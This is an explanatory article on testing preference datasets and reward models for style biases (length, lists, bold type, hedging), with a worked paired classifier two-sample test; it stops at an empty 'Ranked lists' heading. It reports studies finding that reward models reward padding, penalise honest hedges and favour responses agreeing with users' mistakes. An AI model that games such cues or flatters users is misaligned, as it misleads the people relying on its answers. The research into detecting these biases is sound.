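# Testing preference datasets for style differences between chosen and rejected responses

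## Preference pairs, style and quality

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt (a question or request to a language model) and two responses, the one judged better labelled chosen and the other rejected. Developers use these datasets to steer language models towards responses people prefer, often with a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score meant to represent its quality. The labels may come from paid raters, users of a public website or another language model. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the early collections HH-RLHF and Open Assistant relied on human annotators, while UltraFeedback and Nectar used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead.

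A preference label records which response was chosen but not why. If the chosen responses also tend to be longer or contain more bullet points, a reward model can learn to give higher scores to longer responses and those with more bullet points. To check whether a dataset could cause this, auditors need to define "style" carefully and be precise about what their results show.

### From a pair to a score

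*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks which number is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. The chosen response answers 9.9, because 9.9 has a 9 in the tenths place and 9.11 has a 1. The rejected response answers 9.11, wrongly claiming that both numbers have a 9 in the tenths place. Both responses are three short sentences of plain prose, without lists or bold type, and they argue in the same order. Most pairs differ more in style, but a model could hardly learn anything about style from this one.

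Why collect comparisons at all, when raters could simply give marks? *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual reason: a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but can often tell which of two responses is more accurate. The standard way to get from choices back to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the score difference:

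P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers fit a reward model. They often take a language model that has finished supervised training and add a linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. Training then lowers the loss on each pair, −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). Suppose the model first scores the wrong answer, 9.11, one point above the right one. The loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores in opposite directions until the order flips. Once the right answer leads by a point, the loss is 0.31 and the push is about a third as strong. In the next stage, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely,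 with a penalty if the language model drifts too far from its starting point.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to both changes nothing. More important for an audit, the loss doesn't depend on what causes that difference. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that different entries typically contain different responses, so the loss can fall even if the model ignores the prompts completely. It can also fall if the model scores responses by style, or by any other property that winners tend to have and losers tend to lack.

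Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model itself on the same pairs with the same kind of logistic loss, without a separate reward model. It replaces r(x, y) with a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a fixed reference model. So a style difference in the pairs can pass straight into the language model.

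### Where style ends and quality begins

A style feature is a measurable surface property of a response, such as its length in tokens (the word pieces a language model processes) or its number of list items, bold spans, hedges or exclamation marks. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) defines style as "content-agnostic writing characteristics". Quality is the correctness, relevance and usefulness to the user that the dataset's makers want the label to record.

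The line between style and quality is contested. A numbered list helps a reader keep their place when installing a program, but in a reply to someone in mourning it is decorative at best. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, includes four responses on the meaning of "armed robbery" that differ in style, each with a prompt written to suit it. A terse, formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one goes with a request for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Swapping these two responses would leave both users worse off, so the level of formality is part of what makes each response useful.

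Style and substance are even harder to separate in refusals. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, ran an automated search for surface patterns that predict the label in RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. The strongest pattern in the benchmark's safety section was the apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. Presumably the apology is style and the refusal is substance, but a stock phrase of regret conveys both, so counting words cannot distinguish them.

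Raters disagree about style, so their preferences don't give a single definition of quality. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven preference datasets. In one of them, Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's predicted win rate by 48 percentage points, with length held constant. This was also by far the most divisive preference in that dataset, with an estimated 18% of annotators leaning towards paragraphs. Informality helped a response on Reddit and hurt it in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixes these datasets to measure quality is averaging the preferences of several audiences.

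Ratings also don't show why raters value a feature. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with the responses they rewarded. Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature, although the survey of priorities did not include it. People may like length itself or what long answers tend to contain. The owner of a dataset therefore has to decide which features count as style for which kinds of prompt, and it is much better to do this before seeing any results. Someone who classifies the features differently can reach a different conclusion about the same pairs.

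### Three claims about one dataset

The claim that a dataset "has a length bias" can mean three things. A raw difference means that chosen and rejected responses differ in length, without controlling for quality. A conditional difference means that length still predicts the choice among pairs with the same quality difference, and a dataset with one has style-label leakage. Reliance is a property of the model rather than the data, and means that a reward model trained on these pairs gives scores that depend on length.

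A small invented dataset shows how different these can be. It has 100 pairs of answers to arithmetic problems. The raters always choose a correct answer over a wrong one, and choose at random when both answers are correct and equally useful. Correct answers tend to be longer because they include the working.

| Kind of pair | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| One correct, one wrong; the correct one is longer | 60 | 0 |
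| One correct, one wrong; the correct one is shorter | 0 | 20 |
| Both correct and equally useful | 10 | 10 |
| All pairs | 70 | 30 |

A rule that always picks the longer response matches the label on 70 pairs out of 100, so the raw difference is large. But there is no conditional difference, because length adds no information about the label once we know which responses are correct. If only one response is correct, it is always chosen regardless of length, and if both are equally good, the longer one is chosen exactly half the time.

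If the raters favored long answers and gave 18 of the 20 equal pairs to the longer response, the longer response would win 78 pairs out of 100 instead of 70. The dataset would then have style-label leakage, but the change in the total is modest, and nobody could detect the leakage from the total alone.

Even in the original, leak-free version, a reward model may rely on length. A model that can check the arithmetic will get about 90 pairs right (all 80 with a better answer, and half of the rest), and has little to gain from using length. A model too weak to check the arithmetic has no better cue than length and may well learn to use it, although the raters never cared about length. So a model may rely on a feature even when the data show no conditional difference in it. A conditional difference does not guarantee reliance either, as researchers found with an older kind of language data.

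### Classifiers with half the question

The tool for detecting a raw difference is a classifier two-sample test. It pools two samples, trains a classifier to tell which sample each item came from, and tests the classifier on items it has never seen. If the samples come from the same source, the classifier can do no better than chance. If it does clearly better, the samples differ in some way it could detect. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, trace the idea to a 2003 paper by Friedman and note that the result is easy to read because it is the share of items classified correctly. With preference pairs, the two samples are the chosen and rejected responses, and the classifier receives only their style features. Testing for a conditional difference requires holding quality fixed as well.

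Researchers on language data had been running similar experiments for years. In the closest one, Schwartz and colleagues studied a test of common sense in which a program reads four sentences of a story and picks the right ending from two. A single writer wrote both endings in each pair, one that fitted the story and one that did not. The test's creators had tried nine simple methods, and all scored near chance. But a linear classifier using only the endings' length and short sequences of words and characters, without the story, picked the right ending 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best system then known. Right endings were slightly longer and more enthusiastic. Some of that 72.4% probably does not reflect style in the strict sense, because most of the classifier's accuracy came from character sequences, and a sequence like "hate" carries content.

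A year later, the same trick exposed a flaw in SNLI, the best-known dataset in the much larger field of natural language inference. In this task, a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To build SNLI, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Nobody should be able to tell the label from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses. It was right 67% of the time, against 34% for always guessing the most common label. The workers had fallen into habits, such as adding "no" or "nobody" to write contradictions and adding a purpose ("to catch a stick") to write open cases. Length was also a clue, since half of the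 hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were open cases.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, repeated this test on ten datasets, and their classifier beat guessing the most common label on six. The other four may still contain clues, because they were also the smallest, with roughly 10,000 items or fewer, and the classifier may have had too little data to learn from. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar clues in hypotheses written by language models, which also write most of the responses in preference pairs. SNLI itself still contains such clues, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model to find the suspect examples and give them less weight in training.

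Gururangan and colleagues thought that full models, which have access to both sentences, also used these clues. The best of the three models they tested scored 93% on the items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and 73% on the rest. But the rest may be harder for other reasons. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly by editing the context of 600 items so that the correct label changed, while leaving the sentence with the clue alone. A model relying on the clue should have kept giving the old label. RoBERTa, a language model of modest size, instead gave the new label at least 75% of the time in every group except the open cases edited into implications, where it did so only 42% of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that partial-input results are "agnostic warning signs".

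In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced half of the input with a random substitute in ten datasets and found that models' reliance on partial input varied mainly with the data. They also point out that a classifier given half the input is a different model from one given all of it, so its accuracy describes the dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava edited ten clues out of inference examples, which changed the predictions of BERT, a small model, for nine of the clues and those of RoBERTa for six. Removing one clue with an odds ratio of 10 changed neither model's predictions.

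Partial-input results also appear in preference data. Qi and colleagues cut every response in one training set to its first 40%. A reward model trained on the shortened responses scored 76.4% on the benchmark RewardBench, against 75.9% for one trained on the full responses. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt did not help them predict which response people chose. Mao and colleagues gave a trained reward model the wrong prompts, and the score gaps between responses stayed centred on their original values.

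These three cases differ from SNLI, though, because a response on its own can legitimately reveal a good deal about quality, whereas an inference hypothesis on its own should reveal nothing about the label. For example, the first sentence of the rejected response claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which is false whatever the prompt was. A classifier given the full text of the responses would pick up errors like that along with the bullet points, so an audit for style has to restrict the classifier to style features.

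## Length, format and tone biases found in reward models and their data

Length is the most studied style feature and the easiest to count. By 2023 several groups had noticed that language models wrote longer answers after reinforcement learning from a reward model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced this to the reward models and the preference pairs used to train them, whereas most of the earlier groups had dismissed it as a side effect of the learning algorithm.

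### How much of the reward was length

Singhal and colleagues used three preference datasets. In WebGPT, human raters compared long answers to open questions. In Stack, the chosen answer is the one that got more upvotes on the technical question site Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, the worse one under a prompt such as "generate unhelpful outputs". The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, then used it to train a seven-billion-parameter language model. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

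Rewards also rose. To find out how much of the rise came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after reinforcement learning into 20-token length buckets and compared average rewards within each bucket. If the content had improved, answers of about 110 tokens should have scored higher after training than answers of the same length did before it. On WebGPT, they scored almost the same. The average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within buckets, and the researchers estimated that 2% of the gain was not due to length.

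That figure is less reliable than it looks, because few WebGPT answers after training were as short as the old ones, and a length bucket allows a comparison only if it contains answers from both before and after training. In a second run, a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept answers to about 120 tokens. The share not due to length was 15% in that run, which is still small.

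Next, the researchers dropped the reward model and rewarded length alone, using the formula 1 − |length / L − 1|, which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens (156 on WebGPT). On WebGPT, a panel of simulated raters, run on OpenAI's models, preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers trained with the learned reward. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward scored one percentage point higher than the learned reward.

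A preference for long answers does not seem to fully explain the panel's choices, though Singhal and colleagues warn that the panel may have one. On WebGPT, answers from the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of those from the learned reward. They also did better than the longest of eight samples from the original model, which averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model ruled out padding and repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to get longer. If so, the learned reward added very little that a length target could not supply.

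| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs the reward model orders correctly | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

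The first row of these results from Singhal and colleagues shows only a mild bias towards longer responses in the preference pairs. The reward models amplified this bias, most of all on WebGPT, where it was weakest, plausibly because WebGPT's labels are hard to predict from anything else. A reward model that gets only 61.5% of pairs right may fall back on length, much like the model too weak to check the arithmetic.

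The researchers also tracked the score gap on each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs it stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher.

### What newer reward models still get wrong

Developers have since curated their data to remove the bias toward longer responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this worked on five reward models. Four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

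For a set of grade-school maths problems, Fein and colleagues produced a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model indifferent to length should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is normal length or wordy, but none of the five did. The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers at normal length, but it usually preferred the correct answer when it was wordy. Several of the newer models were instead more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was wordy, and Fein and colleagues think that the curation overcorrected. A padded correct answer should still beat a wrong one, although some penalty seems fair because 477 words is far too many for a grade-school problem.

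The length bias seems to have shrunk. Among responses to the same prompt from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. The 2023 models had correlations between 0.55 and 0.72. The comparison is rough because the prompts and responses were different.

Tone biases are worse. When Fein and colleagues put a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is") before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a hedge, although the hedged version would mislead a reader less. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model otherwise got right, the model preferred the response that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.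 Counting hedges in a dataset would reveal a bias against hedging, but no count of surface features would reveal a bias toward agreeing with users' mistakes.

Reward models may also respond to the style of particular language models. To gauge how much a response reads like a given language model's writing, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable it was under that model than under nine others. They did this for 4,800 responses and correlated the results with reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models. The analysis doesn't hold quality fixed, so some of the effect may reflect quality, since text that reads like a good model's writing is often good.

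Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied the same question by training a small reward model 25 times on different subsets of the data, so that each pair was present in 20 runs and absent from 5. If the model orders a pair correctly only in the runs that included it, it has memorised that pair and has no general rule that covers it. They then looked for features of the pairs that predicted memorisation.

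One of their datasets was PRISM, in which about 1,400 people talked to 21 different language models. Which model wrote a response was among the strongest predictors in this dataset, so the reward models had in effect learned which language models people tend to like. When a response from an unpopular model won, the reward models performed moderately well on pairs from their training data and badly on new ones.

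The models treated length the same way. They generalised easily to new pairs in which the longer, more complex response won, but had to memorise the exceptions, including chosen responses of a single word. Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralising, and it fits the confident errors of 2023. They also point out that their results are associational, not causal, and the estimates of performance on each unseen pair are noisy because they come from only five runs.

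Their second dataset, Community Alignment, takes all its responses from one language model, so reward models can't use authorship as a cue. The reward models still did much worse on unseen pairs from less educated participants, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models were instead memorising something about that group's prompts and preferences.

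### Lists, bold type and emojis

Chosen and rejected responses also differ in formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted formatting in four preference datasets. In LMSYS-Arena, where ordinary users compare language models, 39% of chosen responses contain a list, against 32% of rejected ones, and 7.6% contain bold type, against 4.5%. In a dataset they assembled from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, 43% of chosen responses contain bold type, against 17% of rejected ones. Emojis and exclamation marks differ much less, and in RLHFlow, a collection of 700,000 pairs from many open datasets, the rejected responses have slightly more of both.

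These are all raw differences, and better responses may simply use more lists. To isolate the effect of format, Zhang and colleagues removed a given pattern from responses that had it, then had various judges and reward models choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each pattern. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 87% of the time. FsfairX, a reward model trained on RLHFlow, preferred the version with bold type 95.5% of the time and the version with lists 68.5%, but the version with emojis only 15% and the version with exclamation marks 28.5%. All four of FsfairX's preferences run in the same direction as the differences in its training data.

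The biases of Zephyr, a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, match its training data less closely. Zephyr preferred exclamation marks 72% of the time, although UltraFeedback's rejected responses contain more of them, and it was indifferent to lists, although the chosen responses contain more. These figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who nonetheless describe Zephyr's biases as consistent with its data too.

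A small share of biased pairs can make a reward model prefer a particular format. Zhang and colleagues started from 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and removed those with the formatting they were testing. A reward model trained on the remainder preferred responses with lists 51% of the time, about what chance would give. They then added pairs that contained the same response with and without a list, and labelled the version with the list as chosen. The preference for lists rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. The same share of pairs favouring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

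The two responses in each of these pairs differ only in the list, so the pairs teach a preference for lists more cleanly than ordinary pairs do. In real data, the responses also differ in many other ways, and ordinary pairs making up 0.7% of a dataset would presumably teach a much weaker preference. The result should still worry anyone who checks only dataset-wide averages, because a batch of that size from one careless source would change the overall share of chosen responses with lists by less than one percentage point.

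Deleting pairs that contain bold type or lists can remove a reward model's bias toward that formatting, but it can also make the model less accurate. A reward model trained on unfiltered data preferred bold type 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with either kind of formatting, both figures fell to about 50%, but they lost 57% of their data. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on RewardBench's harder chat questions and from 83.1% to 75.5% on its safety questions. Part of that drop may come from training on less than half as many pairs.

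### Datasets with small or reversed differences

Some datasets show hardly any length difference between chosen and rejected responses. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined HH-RLHF, which has about 169,000 pairs. The chosen texts average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. Politeness markers are almost equally common on both sides, the range of tones is similar, and the refusal rate is 72–73% for both.

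These figures may understate the style differences in HH-RLHF. The dataset pairs whole conversations that usually differ only in the last reply. If the averages cover whole conversations, the 16-character gap is still correct, but it is misleadingly small as a percentage, at 1.7% of 940 characters rather than, for example, 8% of a 200-character reply. The shared text would also make the two sides look alike in politeness and refusals, whatever the last replies contained. Length can be informative even when the average gap is small, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. When Oprea and Bâra gave a reward model each response's length as well as its text, accuracy rose from 72% to 75%.

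The synthetic dataset of difficult questions in *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also has a modest length gap. Yin and colleagues generated several responses to each question and used a reward model to pick the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. In a sample of 5,000 questions with five responses each, the chosen responses were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest response won 30.8% of the time. It would win only 20% of the time by chance, so either length had some influence or the longer responses were somewhat better. Yin and colleagues fairly conclude that length was not the dominant factor.

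They used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues found to penalise wordy maths answers. The same reward model can apparently favour shorter answers on one kind of question and longer answers on another.

The direction of the length difference can change even when the selection rule stays the same. In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) sampled 30 responses to each factual question from a single language model. A response gained a point for every sentence whose content recurred in other samples and lost a point for every sentence whose content did not. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, without anyone expressing a preference about length. The chosen responses were longer on average with Llama-3 (478 against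 457) but shorter with Phi-3 (307 against 327). Phi-3 made more one-off statements, so its shorter responses were more likely to score highly.

| Dataset | What decided the label | Length of chosen relative to rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval comparisons | GPT-4 | +36% | Zhang and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Arena | Users | +20% | Zhang and colleagues |
| RLHFlow | Mixed | +19% | Zhang and colleagues |
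| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, from separate ratings | +13% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PiKa | Reward model | +7.5% | Yin and colleagues |
| Llama-3 responses | Consistency across samples | +5% | Chen and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | Human raters | +2% | Oprea and Bâra |
| Phi-3 responses | Consistency across samples | −6% | Chen and colleagues |

An auditor therefore can't assume that a new dataset favours long responses, or that a correction that worked on another dataset will work on this one. Applying a standard length penalty to the Phi-3 pairs, for example, would make their imbalance worse.

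### How the differences get in

The most obvious way these biases enter the data is through the labellers' taste. LMSYS-Arena users chose longer responses with more lists and bold type, and GPT-4 shows the same leanings more strongly. The best evidence about GPT-4 is the test that removed the formatting, because the content stayed the same. The AlpacaEval counts are weaker evidence because they come from matches between 258 language models and GPT-4, and so partly reflect how the winning models write.

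The judge's instructions may also affect the length gap. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each response separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average rating determined which response was labelled as chosen. UltraFeedback has the smallest length gap of the four datasets that Zhang and colleagues measured, and they suggest that the separate ratings kept GPT-4 focused on content. This is plausible, but the four datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses.

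When a reward model labels the preference pairs, as in PiKa, its biases enter the data. If it scores hedged responses lower, the chosen responses will contain fewer hedges, and a reward model later trained on those pairs can learn the same bias even though no person endorsed it.

Style differences can also arise before anyone compares the responses, when the chosen and rejected ones come from different sources. RLCD is a mild case. One language model wrote both responses but under different prompts, and the longer response is the chosen one more often than in WebGPT or Stack. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger case, a dataset built to align language models with a framework of Islamic ethics. Seven experts searched for questions that existing models answered badly, wrote or revised better answers, and paired them with the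 models' bad ones. The chosen response is an expert's in 4,899 of the 5,386 pairs (91%), while the rejected responses come from language models. A language model also tidied the grammar, formatting and style of the experts' finished answers.

A reward model could do well on such pairs by learning to tell the experts' edited prose from raw model output, without learning anything about ethics. The experts sometimes started from a model's answer, which should reduce the difference in style, but collecting more pairs in the same way would not remove it. The remaining 487 pairs are a good test for this problem, because language models wrote both responses. If a reward model does well on the 4,899 pairs and poorly on the 487, it has probably learned to distinguish expert writing from model writing.

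## Running a classifier two-sample test on preference pairs

Comparing average lengths or list counts shows one style difference at a time. A classifier trained only on style features combines them all and gives a single result, the share of unseen pairs in which it correctly identifies the chosen response. This classifier two-sample test is a general statistical method, and its standard form needs some changes to suit preference pairs.

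### The standard test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab take equal numbers of items from two samples and label the first sample 0 and the second 1. They shuffle the items and split them into a training set and a test set. They then train a classifier on the training set to estimate the probability that an item's label is 1, and measure its accuracy on the test set, counting any probability above one half as a prediction of 1. Finally, they compute a p-value, the probability of an accuracy at least this high if both samples came from the same distribution.

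If the samples come from the same distribution, an item's label has no connection with its content, so the classifier has a 1/2 chance of being right on each test item. The number of correct answers among n test items then follows the Binomial(n, 1/2) distribution, with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. With 100 test items, the classifier gets 60 or more right by chance about 3% of the time, but with 1,000 items it almost never gets 600 or more right by chance.

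This holds however accurate the classifier is. A poor classifier can make the test miss a difference, but it doesn't make false alarms more likely. Lopez-Paz and Oquab checked this by drawing both samples from the same normal distribution, at sizes from 25 to 10,000. The false alarm rate stayed within the 5% limit, up to random variation.

### Why pairs need a different version

Two responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. For example, a request for a haiku gets two short answers. The binomial calculation assumes independent test items, so it doesn't strictly apply if both responses from a pair are in the test set. *A new non-parametric test for multivariate paired data* (2020) notes more generally that two-sample tests assume independent samples and are usually unsuitable for paired data.

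The bigger problem is lost sensitivity. Suppose typical response length varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 400 tokens, responses to the same prompt vary around their typical length with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and chosen responses average 20 tokens longer than rejected ones. Assume all the variation is normally distributed, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

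If a classifier receives one response at a time, the lengths have a standard deviation of √(400² + 50²) ≈ 403 tokens. Its best rule is a cut-off halfway between the average chosen and rejected lengths, which is right Φ(20 / (2 × 403)) ≈ 51% of the time. With the same data, if the classifier receives the difference between the two lengths in each pair, the prompt's typical length cancels out. The difference has a mean of 20 tokens and a standard deviation of 50√2 ≈ 71, so guessing that the longer response was chosen is right Φ(20 / 71) ≈ 61% of the time.

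A real dataset of responses graded from cold (−2) to warm (+2) shows a similar pattern. According to *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), a classifier that used only word count predicted the right grade out of five 23.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet the warmest response was longer than the coldest one in the same family 79.5% of the time, by an average of only 7.7 words. These two results aren't directly comparable, because telling two extremes apart is easier than picking one of five grades, but a 7.7-word gap would be easy to miss without comparing responses within families.

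Pairing can also reveal differences that the single-response test cannot detect. For example, raters might prefer 100 words to 200, 200 words to 300, and 300 words to 100. If the dataset has equal numbers of each pair, every length is chosen as often as it is rejected, so the chosen and rejected responses have identical length distributions. But the length difference within a pair always identifies the chosen response, because raters choose the shorter one when the gap is 100 words and the longer one when it is 200.

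### The paired version, step by step

1. Measure the style features of both responses in every pair.
2. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which response to call A and which to call B. Subtract B's features from A's to get the style difference d, and record the label as 1 if A is the chosen response and 0 if B is.
3. Split the data by prompt, so that all pairs from one prompt go into the training set or all go into the held-out set.
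4. Train a classifier on the training pairs to predict the label from d.
5. Count how many held-out pairs it labels correctly. If the two responses have identical features, toss a coin for the answer.
6. Compute a p-value from the binomial distribution or by swapping labels within pairs.

The coin toss in step 2 matters because many datasets store the chosen response first, so a classifier could score 100% by always answering A. Even a milder imbalance can make a model rely on position. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this in *Style over Substance*, where they trained models to predict which of two descriptions of the emotions in a video people prefer. The preferred description was in the same position in 1,000 of 1,625 pairs. Models trained on one order scored 79.7 with the descriptions in one order and 30.9 when they were swapped, so Yang and colleagues trained their main models on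 both orders. An auditor can do the same, but should count each held-out pair only once, because counting both orders doubles the apparent sample size without adding information.

The null hypothesis is that swapping the two responses' style features does not change their joint distribution. If so, d and −d are equally likely, and d does not help predict the label. The number of correct answers is then binomial if the held-out set has one pair per prompt and the prompts are unrelated.

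With logistic regression and no intercept, the model in step 4 is P(A chosen) = σ(w · d), where w has one weight per feature. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score of w · s(y), where s(y) is the list of style features of response y. The style-only classifier is therefore a very small reward model whose only inputs are style features. It gives each response the same probability of being chosen whichever one comes first, so the coin toss changes how each pair is recorded but not the result.

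Splitting the data by prompt keeps the classifier from being tested on responses it saw in training. Many datasets have several pairs for each prompt, and one response may appear in several of them. If a winning response with 412 tokens and seven list items is in both halves, a flexible classifier can memorise it and look accurate without having learned any general rule. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) split their preference data by prompt or question for all the models they trained. Near-duplicate prompts should also stay in the same half.

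A small dataset may not have enough pairs for a separate held-out set. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) describes a solution for a related task, telling human responses from those of language models. It divides the prompts into five groups, trains on three, uses one to decide when to stop training, and tests on the fifth. It then rotates the groups so that every prompt appears in the test set. It computes confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts 10,000 times.

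### From accuracy to a p-value

Suppose an auditor holds out 5,000 pairs, each from a different prompt, and the style-only classifier labels 2,700 of them correctly, an accuracy of 54%. Under the null hypothesis, the expected number correct is 2,500, with a standard deviation of √5,000 / 2 ≈ 35.4. The result is 200 above that, so z = 200 / 35.4 ≈ 5.7, and a result at least this high would occur by chance about once in 130 million tries.

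The confidence interval is more useful than the p-value here. The standard error of the accuracy is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 5,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 52.6% to 55.4%. The estimated effect size ε is 0.04. A classifier would reach the same accuracy on a dataset where style identifies the chosen response in 8% of pairs and is useless in the other 92%, because guessing on the rest would give 8% + 46% = 54%. The evidence for a difference is very strong, but the difference is modest. It is also a raw difference, so it may simply reflect quality.

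The other way to get a p-value is to create fake datasets in which the null hypothesis is true. For every pair, we toss a coin and swap the chosen and rejected labels if it lands heads. We then train a new classifier on the result and measure its held-out accuracy. We do this 999 times. If k of the fake datasets give an accuracy at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1) / 1,000.

Statisticians have used this method since R. A. Fisher described it in 1935, and it is also a familiar way to compare two language-processing systems on the same inputs (*Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics*, 2022). It doesn't require normally distributed data. If the differences are equally likely to be positive or negative, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, at any sample size (*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*,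 2026). The drawback is that 999 rounds can't give a p-value below 0.001, however strong the evidence.

Swapping is unnecessary for the 5,000 pairs above because the binomial calculation is already exact. After cross-validation, swapping is necessary because the classifiers share training data and their errors are no longer independent. Every round then has to repeat the training as well as the scoring. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) recommends retraining in every round for tests with a single held-out set too. With a single held-out set, it is quicker to keep the classifier fixed and swap only the held-out labels. This takes seconds, and the p-value is still valid because the held-out pairs were not used in training.

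Label swaps must stay within pairs. Many software packages shuffle labels across the whole dataset, so some prompts end up with two chosen responses and others with none. *Discriminative calibration* (2023), a study of classifier tests for statistical simulations, shows that shuffling labels across groups of related items gives incorrect p-values, while shuffling within each group is valid.

Suppose the invented dataset from earlier has 1,000 pairs and the auditor tests its average length gap of 20 tokens directly. Swapping labels within pairs gives the average gap a standard error of about 2.3 tokens, so the result is about 8.6 standard errors from zero. Shuffling all the labels mixes the haikus with the business plans and gives a standard error of 18 tokens, so the same gap would look like noise.

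The statistic also has to be one that swapping the labels can change. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for discrimination using sets of six matched profiles, points out that a statistic built from the largest and smallest score in each set stays the same however the labels are shuffled, so the p-value is always 1. The equivalent mistake with preference pairs would be to test the average absolute length gap, which ignores which response was longer.

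#### Ranked lists

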